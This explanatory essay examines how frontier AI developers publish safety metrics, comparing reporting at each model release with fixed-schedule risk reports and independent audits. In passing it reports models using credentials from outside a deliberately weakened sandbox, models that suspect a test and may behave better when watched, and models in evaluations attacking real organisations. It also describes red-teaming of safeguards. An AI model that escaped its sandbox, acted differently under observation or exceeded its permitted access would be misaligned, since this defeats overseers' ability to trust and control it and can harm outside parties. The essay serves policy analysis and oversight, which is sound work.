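# Regular public disclosure of frontier AI safety metrics and restatement of reported results

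## What a published safety result consists of

Under the proposal for regular public disclosure of frontier AI safety metrics, the companies that build the most capable AI models would publish safety metrics on a fixed schedule, an independent body would check the numbers, and the companies would correct earlier figures under rules stated in advance. These companies already test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and publish many of the results, but mostly on the day they release a model and in formats of their own choosing. A safety metric is a number that summarises how a model or its safeguards performed on a defined safety test.

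*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends one. A company that only builds products on another firm's model does not count. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggested thresholds that a lawmaker could check more easily. Its examples were annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year.

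### What the tests measure

Some tests measure dangerous capability, meaning what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one such test, built with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The model receives crashes from an old version of Firefox, sorted into 50 categories, and must turn one of them into a working attack that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Anthropic ran five trials per category. Mythos 5.1 produced a full attack in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%), compared with 88.4% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The test environment leaves out some of the browser's real defences, so the score does not show how often the model would succeed against Firefox as people use it.

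A second group of tests measures a model's tendency to misbehave when nobody has asked it to. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one. Anthropic put its models into more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), where a model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected a test. This evaluation awareness makes a low rate harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

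Other results measure the strength of safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters that block requests, and monitoring. Testers usually probe these by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get past them. Google DeepMind combines automated evaluations with manual red-teaming by specialists, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model, is told when a filter has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another route. Results cannot always be expressed as a percentage. The contractor Trajectory Labs made over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 in roughly 74 hours and obtained no working end-to-end exploit from that model alone, but in four sessions it did get one with the help of a second, weaker model.

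Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether a higher number is better or worse. A score of 98% is alarming in the Firefox test but would be comforting in a test of how often filters stop an attack.

### An invented figure

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its model 1,000 harmful prompts and finds 12 harmful answers. It reports a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. Before the test, it had announced that it would not release the model if the rate exceeded 1.5%.

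The interval reflects sampling error. If the true rate is p and the developer tries n independent prompts, the observed rate varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.34 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range of 0.5% to 1.9%. This symmetrical method works poorly for rare events. Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives the 0.7% to 2.1% in the example.

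The observed rate is below the release limit of 1.5%, but the limit lies inside that range, so the true rate could still exceed it. The developer should state whether its limit applies to the observed rate or the true rate. At the same observed rate, it would need more than 6,000 prompts to bring the top of the interval down to 1.5%. The result is also sensitive to grading, since four more answers judged harmful would have raised the reported rate to 1.6%, above the limit.

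### A real figure, taken apart

Real figures come with more conditions than the invented 1.2%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card reports an overall "harmless response rate" of 94.67% (± 0.73%), the share of harmful prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm. The figure comparable to the 1.2% is therefore the remaining 5.33%.

The test set consists of single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, so the headline rate depends on how many prompts come from each area and language. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5, an earlier release. Most of that gap came from prompts about illegal substances, and a set with fewer of them would have shown a smaller gap. A model could also reach 100% by refusing everything, so Anthropic also publishes the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests (0% for Fable 5.1 in the same setting).

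How many trials stand behind the 94.67%? Neither the table nor its note gives the number, or explains whether the ± marks one standard error or a 95% interval. A reader can work backwards with the formula above. If the responses were independent, ± 0.73 implies about 950 of them on the first reading and about 3,600 on the second. Opus 5 has a margin of only ± 0.16 on what the table presents as the same test. Either Anthropic collected some fourteen times as many responses from Opus 5 or it computed the two margins differently. The Firefox result is easier to use in this respect, because the count of trials stands next to the percentage. (Even there, five attempts at one crash category are not five independent pieces of evidence.)

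A published result also depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Anthropic describes its grading of this test as deliberately conservative. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Many such responses discouraged drug use but still counted against the model because they included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have produced a higher rate from the same answers. In ExploitGym, a public test of hacking ability included in the same card, the model under test also judges whether an attack exploited the intended flaw. The journalist Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since recommended that developers check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the test configuration.

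A score's "configuration" is everything besides the questions that affects it, including the grader and the snapshot, or saved version, of the model tested. Training produces a series of snapshots that behave differently, so two figures in one document can describe different versions of a model. The 94.67% comes from the final snapshot. For much of its biological testing, though, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the training that makes a model refuse, since refusals would have hidden what the model knew. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company used a similar variant to measure that model's skill at running covert influence campaigns.

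Safeguards also make a large difference. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strong filters on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted organisations with looser ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Anthropic obtained the 94.67% with its production safeguards off and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds before the user's first message. With a near-final version of the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer product, the same model scored 99.53% (± 0.08%). The share of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of eleven. Fable 5.1 had the lowest score of the five models in the first column but came within 0.01 points of the highest in the second. Both figures are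 correct, but a developer that published only one would give a very different impression depending on which it chose.

A single-prompt test involves little besides the model, but results on longer tasks also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In ExploitBench, another hacking test, Anthropic used the uniform harness that the test's designers supply, with all safeguards off. It warns that the results may not be comparable with public leaderboard entries.

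Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. It includes how much time they allow (Anthropic reports ExploitGym results for two-hour and six-hour limits), what hints they put in the prompt, and how long they let the model reason. It matters most when a model scores low on a dangerous-capability test, because a low score after little effort is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

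### Where the figures appear

The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model release and which describes tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have developers update the card if they substantially revise the model. Developers also update cards for smaller reasons. OpenAI revised its GPT-5.5 card on April 24, 2026, to add information about safeguards for programmers' access. The card also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation per answer. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's and tests Pro separately only in certain cases.

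A periodic risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in February 2026 and expects to release one every three to six months. They assess the risk from all its models together and consist more of argument than of measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August defends a chain of claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) is low, and uses test results as support. The report also has a coverage date, the day up to which it is meant to be complete. The August edition's was July 15, so a reader in late August could not rely on it for the preceding weeks.

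OpenAI has also tried a continuously updated web page, its Safety Evaluations Hub of May 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the hub would show a subset of results and change over time, whereas a system card records safety at launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page is a running list of system cards, addenda and updates. An addendum leaves the original document in place, but a live page can replace an old figure without trace unless the developer keeps an archive.

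Some disclosures fit none of these formats. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It presented the report as part of an effort to publish standalone reports more often, between cards and Risk Reports.

### Who checks them

Outsiders take part in different ways, and public statements often don't distinguish between them. For example, six technology companies signed a document at the White House in September 2026 that refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

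Evaluators run the tests, and they depend on the developer for access and time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, the UK AI Security Institute and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model but that it received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, independent work often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, which readers of its results need to know for the reasons given above about elicitation.

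In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined one part of the February 2026 Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the reasoning and evidence, including the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

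An auditor checks claims against evidence or a standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which determines whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. The frontier AI audit they describe combines the two. It requires deep access to non-public information because public documents rarely show the exact test conditions or whether the developer left out bad results.

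In the invented example, an evaluator would put its own prompts to the model. A reviewer would ask whether 1,000 prompts are enough to support a decision at a limit of 1.5%. An auditor would check the logs to see whether the count was 12, whether the tested checkpoint was the one released, and whether the developer had run the test several times and reported the best run. METR has been an evaluator in one month and a reviewer in another, so the label has to apply to each piece of work rather than to the organisation.

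Any of them may find a mistake in a figure that is already public. In financial reporting, a restatement is a corrected version of accounts that a company issued with an error. A company doesn't restate last year's profit because this year's is lower, and likewise a developer wouldn't restate the old model's 1.2% because a new model is safer. AI developers already make small corrections of this sort. Anthropic added a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. One of the listed changes corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 had done best on one test from "max" to "high".

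People who want better disclosure disagree about where to begin. Some would keep reporting tied to model releases, when developers decide whether to deploy, and others want a fixed calendar. Advocates of independent audits care less about the date than about whether an outsider has seen the evidence. Others think standard metrics are premature and want developers to publish their underlying evidence first. Narrower disputes underlie these positions. People disagree about whether a figure of 1.2% in one report can be compared with the figure in the next, which number should stand when an auditor's differs from the developer's, how serious an error must be before the developer has to correct it, and whether companies will do any of this unless the law requires it.

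## Reporting at each model release or on a fixed schedule

A developer can publish its safety results when it releases a model, or on fixed dates regardless of what it is releasing at the time. Most publish at release. The choice affects which models the public hears about, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

### The case for reporting at release

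Under Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal, a large developer would publish a system card when it deploys a model, with exceptions for material that could endanger public safety.

The main advantage of reporting at each model release is that everyone knows what the figures describe. A company discards most of the snapshots that training produces. If it reported a figure for "our models in the second quarter", it would have to specify which snapshots the figure covered, and outsiders could not try most of them. By the time of release, the company has settled on one snapshot and one set of safeguards, and its customers use roughly what its testers tested. The 94.67% harmless response rate for Fable 5.1 is informative largely because it describes the final snapshot in a stated configuration.

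Reporting at release also gives people the results when they have decisions to make. Anthropic released Sonnet 5, a cheaper model than its Opus line, on June 30, 2026, with a system card. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the model misbehaved less often overall than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and was much weaker at cybersecurity tasks than the current Opus models. A customer choosing between these models in July could use that information, whereas a quarterly report in September might have come after the customer signed a contract.

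Reporting at each release can also give outsiders leverage. Delaying a launch costs the developer money, so a regulator, a large customer or an outside tester can ask for results as a condition of going ahead. This works only if someone can hold up the launch or the company has bound itself to do so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a written risk assessment is adequate and decide how to proceed. Outsiders who read the results on launch day may have good reasons to object, but they have no formal way to stop the release.

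A rule that requires reporting at each release is also easy to enforce, because anyone can see that a model has come out and look for its system card. To enforce a rule about unreleased models, an outsider first has to find out that they exist.

### Late, rushed and silent

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the standard example of late documentation. Google released an experimental version to the public in late March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google did not think a card was due while the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. A rule that ties the deadline to "release" therefore has to define the word, or a developer can postpone the due date by calling a release experimental.

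Developers can also meet the deadline with poor work. If a company can't launch a model until a document is done, its staff will finish the document on time even if the quality suffers, and each item a regulator adds makes this worse. SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's Astra lost one of its five agreed days, which suggests how little slack there is before a launch. Anthropic reduced this pressure somewhat in February 2026. It had prepared a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and it planned to publish the report shortly after the launch instead of holding the launch for it. The report came out on February 10. A fixed grace period after each release would make this a general rule. Each report would still cover a specific model, but regulators would lose some of the leverage they get from making the launch wait for the report.

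Reporting at release, whether on time or within a grace period, does not cover a model that the company never releases. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff used Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

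How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the measure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, highlights two of the company's figures. On an index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second figure is the one that matters for a model meant to help build other models. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been in April. If Anthropic had disclosed results only at release, the public would have had neither figure.

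Release documents can also miss failures of safeguards in day-to-day operation. A system card records how well a filter performs in a test, but it is poorly suited to showing whether the filter was left off in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had been inactive for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors. The failure was not specific to one model, and the company reported it in a document covering all its models.

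### The argument for a calendar

Advocates of a fixed schedule argue mainly that most of the risk from advanced AI probably comes from what companies do with models before or without releasing them. A model can help design its successor, or be stolen, before the public knows it exists. If the rules treat release as the dangerous moment, people inside and outside the companies may come to believe that models are safe until then. Even those who know better may act as if that were true, because the procedures and deadlines will all be tied to release.

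Their alternative is a report every quarter or, as a second-best, a report within a month or so of each release. The quarterly report would sometimes have to cover unreleased models, for example when a company had used a model internally for longer than a set period and that model was clearly more capable than anything it sold. A minimum level of capability would spare companies the paperwork for trivial cases. The company could also wait a few months before publishing to avoid revealing a coming product.

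Another option is to require disclosure before a company first uses a model internally. Unlike a release rule or a fixed schedule, this would make the information public before the risk begins. Advocates of a fixed schedule mostly reject the idea for now because staff would be even more rushed, the start of internal use gets harder to identify as training becomes more complicated, and companies would resist having to publish details of unannounced models.

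Under any fixed schedule, some models will be in use before the report that covers them, as advocates of such schedules acknowledge. Until that report appears, readers have to treat results for an older model as evidence about a newer one. That is reasonable if progress is fairly gradual and the safeguards have a margin, meaning that they would also be adequate for the models the company might plausibly train over the next several months, ideally six. If a company finds in January that its safeguards are just good enough for its current model, that is weak evidence about the model it will have in May. The finding would still be useful in May if it showed that the safeguards could handle a considerably stronger model. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research sharply, a given margin would cover less time, and companies would have to report more often.

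Whether most of the risk lies inside the companies depends on the threat. The danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon grows when the public gets access, so release is the right time to publish. But a model can begin sabotaging a company's own research on the first day staff give it access to their systems. No single reporting date suits both threats, and people concerned with one will tend to find a timetable designed for the other irrelevant.

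Commenters on the calendar argument have also suggested that auditors should focus more on the organisation than on individual models, checking whether the company has sensible policies on when to test and disclose, and whether it follows them. The exact timetable would then matter less, although somebody would still have to decide what timetable is sensible. They have warned, too, that heavy requirements before release might discourage release altogether. A company could then keep its best models private and use them to speed up its own research without outsiders seeing. That would strengthen the case for a calendar, provided the calendar covers internal models.

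The advocates also concede that it may be too hard to set up anything outside the release process, which companies already have and staff. Anthropic has nevertheless tried, and its rules are a working example of reporting on a fixed schedule.

### Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report must cover every model publicly available on its coverage date, which falls no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic may add later information but does not promise that it will be complete.

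The 30-day allowance was new in this version. Anthropic said it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months, which is hard if staff must make last-minute changes. This is the earlier argument about rushing, applied to a fixed schedule. Anthropic had already worked in a similar way before the rule existed. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied largely on evidence up to August 20 of that year, when the main draft went to reviewers.

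Anthropic includes an internal model in a Risk Report if it was using the model on the coverage date and has determined, by the day of publication, that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. Only risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research and development count, so chemical and biological weapons risks are excluded. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope. In every other case, the company itself decides whether the risks are significantly greater, and there is no numerical threshold.

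Between reports, Anthropic promises an off-cycle update, a separate analysis of a single model, in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis is due when it deploys the model.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those of all the models it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days.

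For models used internally, the 30 days run from the determination, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination after the company starts using a model. The company could therefore use a model heavily for some time without missing a deadline.

The baseline for off-cycle updates also changes, because Anthropic compares a new model with every model it has analysed in any public document, including system cards. Once it had described Model 2 in August, a later public model that only matched Model 2's capabilities would no longer trigger an update. This is reasonable up to a point, because the public has already read an analysis of a model at that level. But two models with equal capabilities can behave differently, and the release rule is based only on capability.

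Anthropic may redact parts of a report for legal, intellectual property, public safety or privacy reasons, and its policy allows for others. Since version 3.4 of the policy, the company has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, so they could notice a misleading redaction. Outside reviewers also have a role, covered in the discussion of audits.

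Finally, in each report, Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what it said in the previous report. It must explain its decisions to use important models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable given what it has since learned. It must also acknowledge missed goals in its published safety roadmap. This is more than most developers promise, but it does not include a review of previously reported numbers. If Anthropic found that a test score in its last report was wrong, this part of the policy would not require it to publish the correct one.

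### The record so far

Anthropic published two Risk Reports between the start of 2026 and early November. The first came in February under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, and the second came on August 14. If the first report appeared on the day the policy took effect, Anthropic published the second 171 days later, ten days before the six-month limit. The third is due by February 14, 2027.

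The company also published analyses of single models in the same year. The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 preceded the first Risk Report by about two weeks, and a risk report on Mythos Preview appeared between the two. Anthropic (2026) has also promised an annual *Public Benefit Report*, but it measures progress against the company's charter in areas as broad as democracy and prosperity, so it does not replace safety metrics.

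A new model can go up to about 210 days without appearing in a Risk Report. A report can be published up to 30 days after its coverage date, and the next report can come up to six months, or about 180 days, after that publication. A model released the day after the coverage date misses the first report and has to wait for the second. Before version 3.4 introduced the 30-day allowance, the limit would have been about 180 days.

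This is close to what the current cycle allows. Anthropic used all 30 days for the August report, which had a coverage date of July 15. The calendar from that date is as follows.

| Date | Event | Days since coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| July 15, 2026 | Coverage date of the second Risk Report | 0 |
| August 14 | Second Risk Report published | 30 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
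| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | 69 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 117 |
| November 14 | Third report due if Anthropic keeps to three months | 122 |
| February 14, 2027 | Third report due if Anthropic takes six months | 214 |

The November release date comes from Anthropic's *Announcements*. The table leaves out two other models from the same period, Opus 5 in July and Sonnet 5.5 in September. Opus 5 missed the August report because it was released after the coverage date, as *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, points out. Customers were already using Opus 5 when the report appeared. Counting the Fable and Mythos pairs as one launch each, Anthropic made five launches in 117 days, or about one every 23 days. At that pace, it would make nine in the longest gap its rules permit. Thezvi remarked that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year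 earlier and now seemed like quite a while.

System cards filled much of the gap. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic made fresh assessments of biological and chemical risks and of how much the models could accelerate AI research. But for the overall risk of catastrophic misalignment, both cards refer back to the August report. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" low, as set out in that report. The report did not guarantee coverage of Opus 5.5, which came out 69 days after the coverage date. The conclusion may well carry over, particularly as the report examined a strong internal model, but readers need to know why it does. The argument for a safety margin is an example of the kind of reason they need.

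A company that releases models as often as Anthropic does will report more frequently under a release rule than on a fixed schedule. The advantage of a fixed schedule is its coverage. Under one, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and the contractor filters, and published 186 pages that thezvi, who had been sceptical of periodic reports, found to be almost entirely new material. He thought Anthropic had revealed a good deal it did not have to. However, a report of that length takes time to check. METR's external review of one section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared 67 days after the report, when several newer models were already out.

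Serious incidents can also come to light after a report's coverage date. Some of Anthropic's evaluations had given models unintended internet access, and in three incidents models attacked real organisations. The earliest took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to the *anthropic follow up letter* from Rep. Casar's office, part of a congressional inquiry. Anthropic began to search its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure and eight days after the coverage date of Anthropic's August report. Under a strict reading of the rules, the company could have left the incidents for the following report. It included them in the August report and cited them as the reason for raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

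On August 31, Anthropic also published a separate update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which described new measures. One is a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the company had reported only on schedule, readers might have waited until February 2027 to learn about these measures.

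A self-imposed reporting schedule lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the one that introduced the coverage date took effect 37 days before the first report to use it. Anthropic logged the change publicly, and nothing suggests that it changed the rule to hide something. But the company writes the timetable, decides which internal models are significant, and can amend both. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an earlier commentary by thezvi, identified flexibility as the policy's basic design principle. After reading the August report, he wrote that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally.

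### What happened to the three-month interval

Anthropic has changed a missed deadline once before, though that deadline was for testing, not publication. The 2023 version of its policy required it to evaluate its models at least every three months. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. The teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

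According to the policy's changelog, teams under the three-month rule had put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. The new rule called for a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, or sooner if the model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute measures scale by both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the training methods.

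This is evidence against very short intervals, and it weakens the idea that only release deadlines make people rush. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. A low score from such a test could have been falsely reassuring, and running the test more often would not have helped.

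On the other hand, doubling the interval is a large response to a three-day overrun. Anthropic could have kept the quarterly date for a short set of standard tests and moved only the demanding ones to six months. Setting a date also let Anthropic report that it was late, which a company that publishes "when ready" cannot do.

### Other developers

OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, introduced in May 2025, was the other prominent attempt to report safety results separately from model launches. The hub showed how OpenAI's models scored on refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), avoiding false statements, and following the developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. Readers could compare several models on one page, which is difficult with separate system cards.

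OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically but did not name an interval. A live page is convenient for comparing models, but it is not a reporting schedule unless updates have due dates. A reader who finds old figures on such a page cannot tell whether nothing has changed, nobody has rerun the tests, or the company has stopped maintaining the page. The tests also mostly covered everyday behaviour in conversation, so they would not have provided information about models in internal use or security failures.

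Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish scheduled reports comparable to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Their published safety documents accompany particular models. The evidence on scheduled reporting therefore comes almost entirely from two reports by one company, which is too little to conclude that others would be as forthcoming.

### A workable combination

Reporting at each release and reporting on a fixed schedule have different weaknesses, so a developer could reasonably do both, with a third kind of document for urgent news. This could triple the paperwork, so before a launch, staff should have to finish only the tests that the launch decision depends on. Longer analysis can go into the scheduled report.

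The scheduled report would appear on fixed dates, preferably every quarter. A window of three to six months lets the company choose a convenient week, and outsiders cannot tell that a report is late until the window has closed. With a quarterly date and the same 30-day allowance, the longest wait for a new model would fall from about 210 days to about 120. The report would list every model the company had released by the coverage date, along with internal models above a stated threshold, and give results for each from a small, stable set of tests. It would describe how the safeguards had worked in practice, including any periods when they were off. It would also identify and explain changes to figures in earlier reports, which Anthropic's current rules do not require. If the company had nothing to report under a heading, it would have to say so, so that readers would not mistake an omission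 for good news.

Companies do not need to run the more demanding tests every quarter. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that a company could repeat them every six months and print the date of the last run beside each result. Readers could then see how old each figure was, and a five-month-old figure is better than a new one from a hurried test.

A release supplement would be a shorter system card. It would name the snapshot and configuration, report the tests that bear on the launch, and focus on differences from the last scheduled report. If the developer relied on a conclusion from that report, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, it would explain why the conclusion also holds for the new model. The supplement would also cover changes to safeguards. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic maintains the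 safeguards are as robust as before. The supplement should include the attack test results next to that figure, because weaker filters would also produce fewer blocks. It would list any tests unfinished on launch day, with the dates on which their results would follow.

The event-driven update would cover serious incidents, failed safeguards, newly important internal models and significant errors in published figures. It can be brief and incomplete. Readers need to know what happened, when it began, when the company found it, what the company has done so far, and which published statements they should no longer rely on. For an incident, the deadline should run from discovery. For an internal model, it should run from a fact that an auditor could later check, such as the day more than a set number of employees had access, because a company could delay a deadline based on its own judgement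 by postponing that judgement. Thirty days may be reasonable for analysing a new internal model, but it is too long for an attack on somebody else's computers. Anthropic took less time than that in July, when it began its search on the 23rd and the public knew of the three breaches by the end of the month.

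## The case for independent audit of published results

With a fixed schedule, readers know when safety results will appear, but they still have to trust the company that produced them. Supporters of independent audits think this need for trust is a bigger problem than the timing. The company holds most of the evidence that would confirm or refute a safety figure, and some of it cannot be made public.

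Some gaps in published results are easy to close. For example, Anthropic could add a table column showing how many responses Fable 5.1's harmless response rate is based on. But it couldn't safely publish the questions and answers from a biological weapons test, or a list of the blind spots in its internal monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in a frontier developer, because many details are legitimately confidential, others make sense only to experts, and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Investors rely on auditors to inspect a company's invoices, and the paper proposes the same division of labour for AI safety. Its lead author works at an institute devoted to AI auditing, and its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, nonprofits that would probably do some of the work.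 They know the practical obstacles well, but they are also recommending more of the kind of work they do.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, because checking only one product can mislead. Good filters on a public chatbot don't help much if a thief can copy the model's weights from a badly protected server and run them without the filters.

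Audits vary in depth, and readers need to know how deep each one went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026. They call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates assume heavy investment in new methods.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
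| 2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Also the weights of all models, relevant internal messages, any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

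At level 1, the auditor runs its own tests on the model but otherwise relies heavily on what the company says. It can find obvious gaps in the safeguards and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. It will probably miss abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal, and it can't tell whether staff follow the documented procedures.

A level 2 auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. It can catch carelessness or selective reporting of favourable results, but it assumes that the parts it samples are typical of the rest and that nobody is deliberately deceiving it.

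Level 3 removes most of that second assumption. The auditor can examine anything it likes over several years, and it can compare the company's use of computing power with its declared training runs to find hidden ones. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. Very sophisticated deception could still get through, for example if employees tampered with the monitoring that the auditor relies on.

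Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. Several independently chosen teams would inspect the hardware as well as the software, and whistleblowers would receive rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Only a completely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, should defeat these checks.

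The proposal sets level 1 as the minimum across frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For published safety metrics, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most, because level 2 is the lowest level at which the auditor sees test logs.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. They propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and that the finding lapse when any of them changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave the rest to automated monitoring. For example, a finding about Fable 5.1's behaviour under the claude.ai system prompt would need review whenever Anthropic edited that prompt. Some edits are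 trivial, though, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should void a finding.

### Checking a safety report

Suppose an auditor receives a periodic report containing the invented result from earlier, 12 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. That is a rate of 1.2%, below the release limit of 1.5%.

The auditor would first check whether the model the developer tested is the one it now sells. An auditor with access to the weights can compare the files. Without that access, a level 2 auditor can build a statistical signature from each model's outputs and check whether the signatures match. The filters and the system prompt also have to match.

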